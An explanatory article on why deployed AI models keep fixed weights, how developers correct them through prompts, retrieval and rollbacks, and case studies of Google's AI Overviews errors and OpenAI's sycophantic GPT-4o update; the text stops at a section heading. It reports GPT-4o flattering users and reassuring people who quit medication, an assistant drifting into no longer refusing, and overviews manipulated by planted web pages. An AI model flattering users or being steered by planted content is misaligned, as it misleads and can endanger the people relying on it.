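# Fixed weights after release: how deployed AI systems are corrected and what they cannot learn

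## What stays fixed when a model is released, and why

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers write the procedure that combines the weights with an input. Training sets the weights by changing them a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to what the developer wants. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights.

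Most networks stop learning when their developer releases them. Their weights are then fixed, or frozen, until the developer releases another set. A mistake the system makes in public doesn't change those weights, so the developer has to correct it by changing what surrounds the model, returning to an older version, or training again. How much each method can correct depends on what training changes in a network and what ordinary use leaves unchanged.

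### One training step

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the first and longest stage of training, the text comes from existing documents, so the correct next token is known and the developer can score the model by the probability it gave that token. The usual score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of this probability. The loss is 1.61 if the model gave the correct token a 20% chance and 0.69 if it gave a 50% chance. The developer trains the model to reduce the loss.

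Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets out a single step both as equations and as a few lines of code. First comes a forward pass, which runs the text through the network and yields the loss. A backward pass then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Last, a rule called the optimiser moves every weight a short way downhill. In its simplest form the rule is

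new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses.

A network with one weight shows how training works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight of 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9. The network outputs 6, so the squared-error loss is (6 − 9)² = 9, and the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.18 = 2.18, the output becomes 6.54 and the loss drops to about 6.05. Training a large model repeats this step many times, adjusting billions of weights at once, on between 1 and 20 trillion tokens of text, by Krishnamurthy's figures.

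Inference, which means running a network to get an output, uses only the forward pass. If the toy network receives an input of 5, it multiplies 5 by its weight of 2.18 and returns 10.9. This does not change the weight. There is no correct answer to compare the output with, so there is no loss or gradient with which to update it. A chatbot runs a forward pass for each token of its reply. It computes the probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. To avoid repeating work, it also keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a cache. The text and the cache grow during the conversation, but the weights stay the same.

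That growing text can still change a model's behaviour a good deal. A model that sees three dates rewritten in an unusual format will probably write the fourth in the same format. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the effect disappears when the text is removed. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper on continual adaptation, calls the model's weights "slow" weights and the text in front of it "fast" weights. In ordinary talk, "learning" can mean a change to either one, which causes some confusion about what chatbots do.

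### The release cycle

Training on raw documents produces a model that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Most also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, called the reward signal, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score can come from human raters, a second network trained to predict such ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. At intervals, developers save a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the weights at that moment. They can later test it, deploy it, or redeploy it if its replacement fails.

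Developers follow a fairly standard order when they release a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives it as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer then collects feedback from use, fine-tunes a new version, evaluates it and deploys it. The feedback may well include users' conversations. So a chatbot learns nothing from a conversation while it is going on, but the next version may be trained on that conversation.

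The alternative is continual learning, in which a system acquires new knowledge or skills over time while keeping the old ones. Its most direct form is online learning, where the weights change as data arrives during use. The Oxford group's imaginary coding assistant, which finished training in January, shows why continual learning is appealing. It doesn't know about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a team's code after the team has corrected it a hundred times.

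### What can change around the weights

A deployed system is more than a network, and developers can alter most of the rest within minutes or days:

- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's text in every conversation. OpenAI also calls it a developer prompt. An edited prompt changes what the model reads from then on.
- Retrieval fetches documents at the time of a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Add, correct or delete a document and the answers that draw on it can change.
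- Stored notes about the user hold things like a name, a job or a preferred tone, which the software inserts into later conversations.
- Filters are separate programs, some of them small neural networks, that inspect a question or an answer and block it.
- Rules decide when the model answers at all. A search engine can show an AI summary for one sort of query and a plain list of links for another.

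Stored notes let a chatbot greet a returning user by name without any change to its weights, though many people believe it has retrained itself on that user. Suppose Ana tells a chatbot her name. The software around the model writes a line to a database, something like "the user's name is Ana". When she comes back a week later, the software copies this line into the text ahead of her first message, where the model reads it like any other text. Within a single conversation the database isn't needed, because her earlier message is still part of the text. If Ana deletes the note, the name is gone, and no other user's chatbot ever had it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise distinguishes looking something up, as when a chatbot recalls a name or reads an uploaded file, from changing the weights.

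Correcting text is also much easier than correcting weights. An operator who finds a harmful document among those the system retrieves can delete it. A harmful pattern learned in training isn't stored in a single place in the weights, and the Oxford group writes that nobody knows how to remove it reliably.

The weakness of these outer fixes is that they can change too few answers or too many. Every correction has a scope, the set of inputs whose answers it should change. Deleting one bad web page fixes the answers that came from that page, but not those that come from similar pages. A word filter blocks harmless uses along with harmful ones. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the resulting routine, in which someone patches the prompt and closes the ticket, and later the same class of mistake returns. This is a newsletter's impression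 rather than a measurement, but it has a simple explanation, since an instruction about one failure doesn't change the weights that produced it.

### Memory and computation

Updating the weights during use would address that cause, but developers don't do it, partly because of the computing resources it would take. The weights of a model with 100 billion weights, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, fill 200 gigabytes. Inference needs this one copy plus the caches of the conversations in progress.

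Training needs far more memory. The simple update rule above uses only the current gradient, but Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of each move. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated that training with Adam takes 16 bytes per weight in the common setup where the network computes in 16-bit numbers and the optimiser in 32-bit ones. Their accounting remains a standard convention, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same figure.

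| Held in memory | Bytes per weight | For 100 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 200 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 200 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 400 GB |
| Adam's average of gradients | 4 | 400 GB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | 4 | 400 GB |
| Total for training | 16 | 1,600 GB |

Inference requires only the memory in the first row. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many data centres use for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Three H100s can hold the model for inference, but training it takes nearly all the memory of twenty.

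The twenty leave no room for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs but inference can discard almost immediately. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that these take around 60 gigabytes for a model of this size working on 32 texts at a time, even when some are recomputed instead of stored. Activations take up more memory as the amount of text in a step grows. *All About Transformer Inference*, in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates 2.5 terabytes of activations for training a model of only 13 billion weights, which needs 26 gigabytes at inference. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, training all the weights of a model usually takes about ten times as many processors as running it.

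The difference in computation is smaller. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token, here 200 billion. The backward pass needs about twice as many because, as *CWM* (2025) explains in deriving the formula, it computes slopes with respect to both the weights and each layer's inputs. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 600 billion. This estimate goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and leaves out a term that matters for very long texts. A provider that served a conversation and later trained on it would use 2N operations per token and then another 6N, four times as many as serving alone.

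Four times the computation is expensive at the scale of a popular chatbot, but it would not make learning impossible, and the provider could do the training on separate machines. The cost becomes prohibitive if each user has their own weights.

### Why users share one copy

To produce one token, a processor has to move every weight from its memory to its arithmetic units. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* calculates that an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to move 80 gigabytes at 3.3 terabytes a second. If 200 gigabytes of weights were split across three H100s, each would need about 20 milliseconds to read its share. A single user would therefore get at most about 50 tokens a second from three expensive processors, whose arithmetic units would be idle nearly all of that time.

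The remedy is batching. Once a weight has arrived at the arithmetic units, the processor can apply it to a second user's token, and a third's, before fetching the next weight. How To Scale Your Model calculates how many users this can go on for. Google's TPU v5e chip performs 197 trillion operations a second and reads 820 billion bytes a second, or about 240 operations for every byte. A 16-bit weight is two bytes and needs two operations per user, which is one operation per byte. So the arithmetic takes as long as the reading when about 240 users share the pass, and up to that point an additional user costs almost nothing as far as the weights are concerned. The caches are another matter, since each conversation has its own. The book's formula for the time of one step has a term for each:

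time per step = users × cache size ÷ memory speed + the larger of (2 × users × number of weights ÷ operations per second) and (size of the weights ÷ memory speed)

The size of the weights appears once, whatever the number of users.

Commercial batches are larger still. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, estimated about 2,000 conversations per pass for a model that uses only a fraction of its weights on each token. A new batch starts about every 20 milliseconds with whichever requests are ready, which he compared to trains leaving on a schedule. He said the economics can be a thousand times worse without batching.

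If each of 240 users had a private, slightly different copy of the 100-billion-weight model, the copies would fill 48 terabytes. Storing them would take 600 H100s, whereas three were enough for the shared model. The bigger problem is that weights read from one user's copy can't be used to produce another user's tokens. Each user would therefore need a set of processors to read 200 gigabytes for every token, as in the single-user case above.

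Pope's factor of a thousand is an upper figure, and the loss can be much smaller when the caches are large. In Llama 2 13B, an older open model with unusually large caches, the cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes, a quarter of the size of the weights. How To Scale Your Model calculates that serving 240 conversations at once instead of one would raise this model's total output from 201 to 964 tokens a second, less than fivefold, and that eight TPU chips have memory for only 16. With caches a fifth the size, as in later designs, the gain is nineteenfold. Private weights would also cost little for a customer who fills a batch alone, for example with hundreds of software agents on the same job. For an ordinary user with one conversation, a separate full copy multiplies the price by between roughly five and several hundred.

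### Adapters

A user's private weights need not be a full copy, though. An adapter is a small set of extra trainable weights added to a model whose main weights stay fixed. The common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. The weights of a network sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Where the original model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted model computes

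output = Wx + BAx

and training changes only A and B. These two are thin. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67.1 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 pairs a B of 8,192 by 16 with an A of 16 by 8,192, which together contain 262,144, or 0.4% as many. B starts out as all zeros, so that the adapted model begins exactly where the original left off.

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they found that a change of rank one or two could be enough. In one set-up, each adapter took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. One shared model with a hundred adapters took 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the optimiser stores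 nothing for weights that stay fixed.

If each user's adapter is 0.4% of the size of the full 100-billion-weight model, it takes up about 0.8 gigabytes. All 240 adapters then need about 190 gigabytes, roughly the storage for one more copy of the model instead of 239 more.

Adapters also restore most, but not all, of the advantage of batching. The processor can multiply every user's input by the shared W in one operation. BA differs from user to user, however, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that the separate adapters cannot join the same multiplication. Adding BA to W in advance avoids any loss of speed, but the result is a full private copy again. *S-LoRA* (2023) solved much of this problem by keeping thousands of adapters in a server's main memory, fetching those that current requests needed and grouping the small multiplications efficiently.

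In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much using many adapters at once still slows a current serving program. With the batch held at 256 requests, raising the number of different adapters in it from 8 to 128 increased the time per step from 21.91 to 48.82 milliseconds on Llama-3.2-3B, a model of about three billion weights, and from 35.72 to 80.04 milliseconds on the larger Mistral-7B. Some of the slowdown was avoidable, because the program reserved room for a full batch for every adapter. Reserving only what the busiest adapter needed cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%. Even without that fix, steps took a little over twice as long, which is a much smaller problem than serving full copies of the model.

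Companies already sell this. vLLM (2026), the project behind that serving program, gives the example of five customers who each use a tenth of a GPU and can share one through adapters. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes a catalogue of a million adapters for a shared model, where each server loads only the few needed for its current requests.

Whether an adapter has enough capacity depends on what it has to learn. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of training after the first stage, but learned less efficiently on datasets too large for the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning even rank 1 was enough, because a score carries so little information. Thinking Machines estimated that a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplied 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter for an eight-billion-weight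 model had three million weights. One person's corrections would presumably fit in an adapter too.

Cost therefore rules out a full private copy of the model for each user, but not private adapters. It also doesn't rule out retraining one shared copy every few hours on everyone's feedback, since all users would still use the same weights. Yet *MinT* exports each adapter as a frozen, numbered revision before anyone uses it, which repeats the ordinary release cycle on a smaller scale.

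### Reasons other than cost

One reason for that caution is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. New training changes the same weights that hold the model's earlier abilities and its learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

A system that learns from its users also learns from the hostile ones, as Microsoft found with its chatbot Tay. Harm can also arise without an attack, as in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's hypothetical assistant, which gradually stops refusing requests because it learns from satisfied users, most of whom had honest reasons for objecting to a refusal.

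Safety tests, and the approvals based on them, apply only to the version that was tested. Once the weights change, the results describe a model that is no longer in use.

Fixed weights also make failures easier to reproduce. An engineer who has the exact version and the full input can rerun the model to look for the cause of a bad answer, and can go back to a known earlier version if the search takes too long. If the weights change every hour, the model that gave the answer may no longer exist unless someone saved it.

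The last reason is privacy. A shared model trained on Ana's messages may repeat parts of them to a stranger, and she cannot delete them from the weights the way she could delete a stored note.

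## Google's AI Overviews and the advice to eat rocks

In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above the ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of summaries with advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Some of the screenshots were fake, but Google confirmed that these two answers were real. The corrections it then described all changed the system around the model, so the case gives a fair idea of how much such corrections can fix.

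*AI features and your website*, Google's guide for site owners, describes how an AI Overview draws on several related searches for one question. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* adds that the older retrieval and ranking systems still find the pages, and the AI works on top of them. A language model turns those pages into a few paragraphs with links. Google applies separate rules to decide whether to show the summary. According to its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, the summary should appear only where it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. An answer can therefore go wrong in the choice of pages, in the writing, or in the decision to show it.

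### Where the advice came from

The technology writer Gruber (2024) recorded Google's AI Overview for the query "how many rocks should i eat" on 23 May. According to the overview, geologists at UC Berkeley recommend eating at least one small rock a day for the minerals and vitamins. It added that some people advise against pebbles because they can get stuck in the large intestine. *Google's AI search setback*, in the newsletter Platformer, reports another test of the query, which returned a recommendation of one to three rocks a day.

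The geologists came from an article in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. In it, a Dr Joseph Granger recommends a serving of pebbles, geodes or gravel with a meal, and suggests that people who dislike the texture hide the rocks in peanut butter or ice cream. ResFrac, a geological software company, had posted the opening of the article on its site in 2021 because the geophysicist in the article's photograph was one of its advisers. The company added a note to its post, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), welcoming its new "AI visitors" and confirming that the overview listed it as a source.

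Google explained the incident as a "data void", a question on which the web has very little good material. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any page discusses it seriously. A ranking system can only order the pages that exist. A joke about how much salt is safe to eat would be one page among thousands of medical ones, but the joke about rocks was one of very few pages on its subject. This copy of it was also on the website of a company that works with rocks, which probably made the problem worse.

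The model then summarised the page the search had supplied. The text that ResFrac posted includes the Berkeley geologists, the one small rock per day, the vitamins and the digestive health. It doesn't include the warning about the large intestine, which must have come from another page or from the model's weights.

The close match in wording suggests that the advice came mostly from ResFrac's web page, not from the model's training, although ResFrac called the episode a case study in the training of language models. If the weights had encoded a belief that rocks are nutritious, the model would recommend eating them even without a web page, and deleting ResFrac's page would make no difference. Developers would have to change the weights, as later experiments have tried to do. When the error comes from a page, Google can stop using that page.

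The failure came partly from the weights. Most people who read about gravel in ice cream would recognise a joke, but this model, with whatever instructions Google had given it, did not. Recognising satire is a general skill, so improving it takes more than deleting a false fact. Google could work around the weakness by keeping satire out of the model's input.

A later error looks more like it came from outdated information in the model's weights. In late 2025 a Toronto data analyst, Stephen Punwasi, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview's answer was that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, and it appeared directly above a Daily Mail headline about the death, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article. A model that finished training while Hogan was alive could easily produce that answer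 if it relied on its weights over the search results, though a poor choice of pages could also explain it.

### What Google changed

By the end of the month Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, and it publicly described some of them. It didn't publish the designs, but the descriptions are clear enough to tell which part of the system each change affected.

| Change | Part of the system | Effect |
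|---|---|---|
| Better detection of nonsensical queries | Decision to show an overview | The searcher sees ordinary links |
| Less satire and humour | Choice of pages | Articles like The Onion's are less likely to reach the model |
| Less user-generated content where it could mislead | Choice of pages | Forum jokes are less likely to reach the model |
| Restrictions on queries where overviews had proved less helpful, with further ones for health | Decision to show an overview | A whole class of questions gets ordinary links |
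| Removal of answers that break content policy | Individual answers | One overview disappears |

None of these changes requires new weights. Google listed only a sample, so it may also have retrained the model, but it did not need to do so to stop the advice about rocks. Platformer's author, who had seen the advice himself, reported within days that it was gone.

Google wrote that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one and prefers updates that help with broad sets of queries, including ones it has never seen. Most of the updates it listed fit that description. Detecting nonsensical questions should catch one about eating bricks as well as one about eating rocks. It would not have caught the glue answer in Gruber's example, because the search, "cheese not sticking to pizza", was a sensible one. A Google spokesperson had said the viral mistakes came from very uncommon queries. Platformer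 objected that several came from straightforward queries that the old search engine had handled without trouble, such as questions about the religion of American presidents.

The change most relevant to the glue answer was the limit on user-generated content, since 9to5Google traced the tip to a decade-old joke on the discussion site Reddit. But Google describes forums as often a great source of first-hand information, so limiting them also excludes good advice.

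Withholding overviews for a whole class of searches removes more useful information, because the correct answers disappear too. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) cites research by the marketing company BrightEdge in which the share of searches with an overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the numbers, saying BrightEdge had used a narrow set of queries that included searches by people who had opted out of the feature. 9to5Google also reported that overviews were appearing far less often. The size of the drop is uncertain, but some of the improvement in that period came from answering fewer questions.

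Google also reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Google defines a violation as content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, so the figure leaves out ordinary errors such as a wrong date or a misread web page. If one overview in ten were wrong, 7 million queries would yield 700,000 wrong answers, and the number of violations could still be below one. The figure includes only the violations that Google found. It is also based on unique queries, so a bad answer to a question that a million people ask counts the same as one that a single person sees. Google gave no number for accuracy and wrote only that overviews did about as well in its tests as featured snippets, an older feature that displays an excerpt from a web page above the results.

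### Glue again

The glue advice reappeared in June. Colin McMillen, a software developer, found that searching for "how much glue to add to pizza" produced an overview whose answer came from news articles about Google's original mistake. The Verge got the same result. According to Roytburg, one of the cited articles was from Business Insider.

This got past the new limits because Business Insider is not a forum and its article was not satire. The coverage had partly filled the data void on pizza and glue with pages from established news sites that repeated the recommended quantity. A person reading those pages would understand that the advice was a mistake, but the overview gave the quantity without that context. According to 9to5Google, a featured snippet displayed the same information. Since a snippet is an excerpt, the problem evidently started before the model wrote anything.

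Google then stopped showing overviews for that search and similar ones. When Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune tried various combinations of pizza, cheese and glue, no overviews appeared. She compares the loop to "Google bombing", a prank of the 2000s in which people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography from enough websites to make it the top result. Google changed its ranking algorithm to prevent this in 2007. Unlike the pranksters, the journalists in 2024 reinforced the error unintentionally by reporting it.

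People can also mislead Google on purpose. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship in South Dakota that he had invented. According to The Star, a day later Google put him at the top of its own list and cited the championship. A Google spokesperson replied that its ranking and safety protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples are searches people wouldn't actually do. The company had made a similar argument about rocks two years earlier. That defence is reasonable for hot dogs, because a data void is a question that few people ask, but it is much weaker for medical questions.

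### The liver tests

In early 2025, the British Liver Trust (2026), a charity, noticed a problem with the overview for "What is the normal range for liver blood tests". The details are in Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report that British health charities compiled that May. The overview gave numbers that were accurate only for adult men and ignored how the ranges vary with sex, ethnicity and age. Three of its sources were American and one was Indian, and the charities warned that its figures could differ from what British doctors consider normal by up to a factor of ten. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a reader whose number was inside the range might skip a follow-up appointment they needed.

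The charities presented their report to Google in July 2025, according to the Patient Information Forum. In January 2026 The Guardian published an investigation that included the liver example. Within days Google removed the overviews for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that the searches "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced overviews. LFT usually stands for liver function test, so these were the same question in words a patient might copy from a results sheet. Google told the newspaper that it was reviewing the new examples.

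A few hours after The Guardian reported the removals, TechCrunch tried several of the queries and saw no overviews, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns*. Google probably widened the block, but a handful of searches can't confirm this because overviews vary from one search to the next. Two days later Gizmodo, in *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), found short excerpts from ordinary results in place of the two original summaries. Searchers could still get an AI-written answer by putting the question to AI Mode, Google's separate chatbot-style search, which Google continued to offer as an option.

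The technical part of this correction took days at most, and possibly hours. The rest of the delay came from the six months between the charities' presentation and the newspaper's report.

Google declined to comment on individual removals. Where overviews miss context, a spokesperson said, "we work to make broad improvements". The company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate" and high-quality websites supported it. Accurate information can still mislead, because a range that is correct for an American laboratory's patients can be wrong for a woman in Leeds. Nothing in the 2024 list would have caught such an answer either, since the question was sensible and the sources were serious.

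Two other answers from the investigation had different outcomes. One overview had described the pap test as a screening test for vaginal cancer, when it screens for cervical cancer. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* found that the search still produced an overview, but the new text distinguished the two correctly. This repair is better than removal because the searcher still gets an answer. Another overview had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this completely incorrect and dangerous, because many patients need such foods to keep up their weight for treatment. Google defended the answer, saying that it cited reputable sources and that the right advice depends on the patient.

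An outsider can sometimes correct an overview without Google's involvement. The MS Society, a British multiple sclerosis charity, noticed by chance that one overview treated primary and secondary progressive MS as successive stages of the disease, when they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. It published a web page on exactly this point, and the overview changed to the right answer. The charities' report says this "retrained the result", but the change didn't require any training, because the charity had given the search system a better page to find. The report concludes that charities lack the resources to keep finding and fixing such mistakes.

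The British Liver Trust welcomed the liver correction at the end of January but warned that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading overview.

### What a new model changed

For The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested how the feature performed before and after its weights changed. It ran the same 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second.

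The questions came from OpenAI's SimpleQA test. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) explains that each question had to have a single indisputable answer that doesn't change over time, and that one of two older OpenAI models had to have answered it incorrectly. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes Oumi's method. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the known one. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then checked every claim in the overview against the cited passages.

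This second check produced the less welcome result. It used a much smaller sample, the 158 questions for which Oumi could reliably collect the overview and its sources in both rounds.

| Result for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right answer, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

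The Times reported the bottom row as the share of *correct* answers that their sources didn't fully support, but Webb's figures show that it is a share of all 158 answers. Among correct answers, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. With so few questions, chance could shift the 19-point rise in the table by roughly 11 points either way, so it is fairly certain that the share rose, but not by how much.

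The label "unsupported" is also broad, because it applies to an overview if any one of its claims lacks support, even when the sources confirm the answer to the question. Some of the rise could therefore come from Gemini 3 writing longer overviews, which contain more claims. Oumi also couldn't see what Google had given the model to read, so a claim missing from the cited passages may come from elsewhere on the same page, from a page the overview didn't cite, or from the model's weights. The last possibility matters most for correction, because if the newer model adds more facts from memory, Google can't fix errors in them by removing a bad source.

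Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble what people search for. Webb answers the first point that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results on a cleaned-up version that Google made. On the second, Oumi's staff checked a sample by hand and found few mistakes, but for HallOumi the sample was only 25 overviews. Oumi also has a commercial interest, because it sells tools for building this kind of checking model.

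The third objection is the strongest. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz it was "somewhat valid", though he defended outside tests as necessary. Questions chosen because a model once failed them will produce more errors than ordinary ones. This undermines the claim, widely repeated from the Times, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, but that holds only if every search produces an overview and is as hard as SimpleQA. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries aren't*, reports a separate analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support from its source, compared with one in three in Oumi's test. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that Oumi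 didn't measure whether people would have done any better with ordinary search results.

These objections matter less for the comparison between the two rounds, because both used the same questions. Errors fell from 15% to 9%, most plausibly because the new model was better at reading its sources. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the organisation's own website, which lists him, but the overview reported no record of his induction. Asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism site but named the wrong river. A model that reads more carefully can prevent such mistakes, but filtering sources can't, because the sources were correct. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, though, as Google could have changed its ranking or its rules during the same four months.

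Retrieval seems to contribute even more to accuracy than the model does. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search. If that test is roughly comparable with Oumi's, search removed about two-thirds of the errors.

New kinds of mistake have appeared since. In May 2026 overviews treated a search for the word "ignore" as a command instead of a request for a definition, which Google's head of search confirmed to MediaPost (*The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally*, 2026). A month later, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) described a user who searched for the phrase "you mean a lot to me" and got an apparently flirtatious reply. Google had launched another model, Gemini 3.5, in May, but it is unclear whether it caused either fault. The nonsense detector of 2024 would do little to prevent such faults, since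 people look up ordinary words and phrases all the time.

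## GPT-4o's flattering update and the return to an older version

Google corrected AI Overviews mostly by changing what surrounded the model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o introduced a fault in the weights themselves, and OpenAI corrected it mainly by restoring an older set. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes reassuring replies to people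 who said they had stopped taking their medication.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Tuesday that free users already had the older version and paying users would get it later that day.

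The software developer Simon Willison published the wording of the Sunday fix, taken from leaked copies of the prompt, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt instructed the model to try to "match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first blamed the old prompt and called the new one an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about vibes hadn't caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback.

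Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, suggested that a prompt wasn't enough because sycophancy learned in fine-tuning is in the model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in effect than further training. The company later relied on a system prompt for longer than it had with GPT-4o, though, to suppress an odd habit in its GPT-5 models.

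### How separate improvements combined into a fault

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, its engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them in a single model. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weighting of these signals determines how the model behaves.

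The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a user presents a poor business plan and the model writes two replies. The frank reply scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval. The flattering one scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. The total reward depends on the weight that each score gets:

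| Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours the reply with the higher total score. Raising the weight on approval from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the frank reply ahead, so a test of that change alone shows no harm. A second change of the same size puts the flattering reply ahead, even though the quality scores have not changed.

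OpenAI hasn't published its real signals or weights, so nobody outside the company can check how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler account, OpenAI's teams found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Any developer that trains on users' reactions runs a similar risk, including the coding company Cursor, which trains on them every few hours.

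### Why the tests missed it

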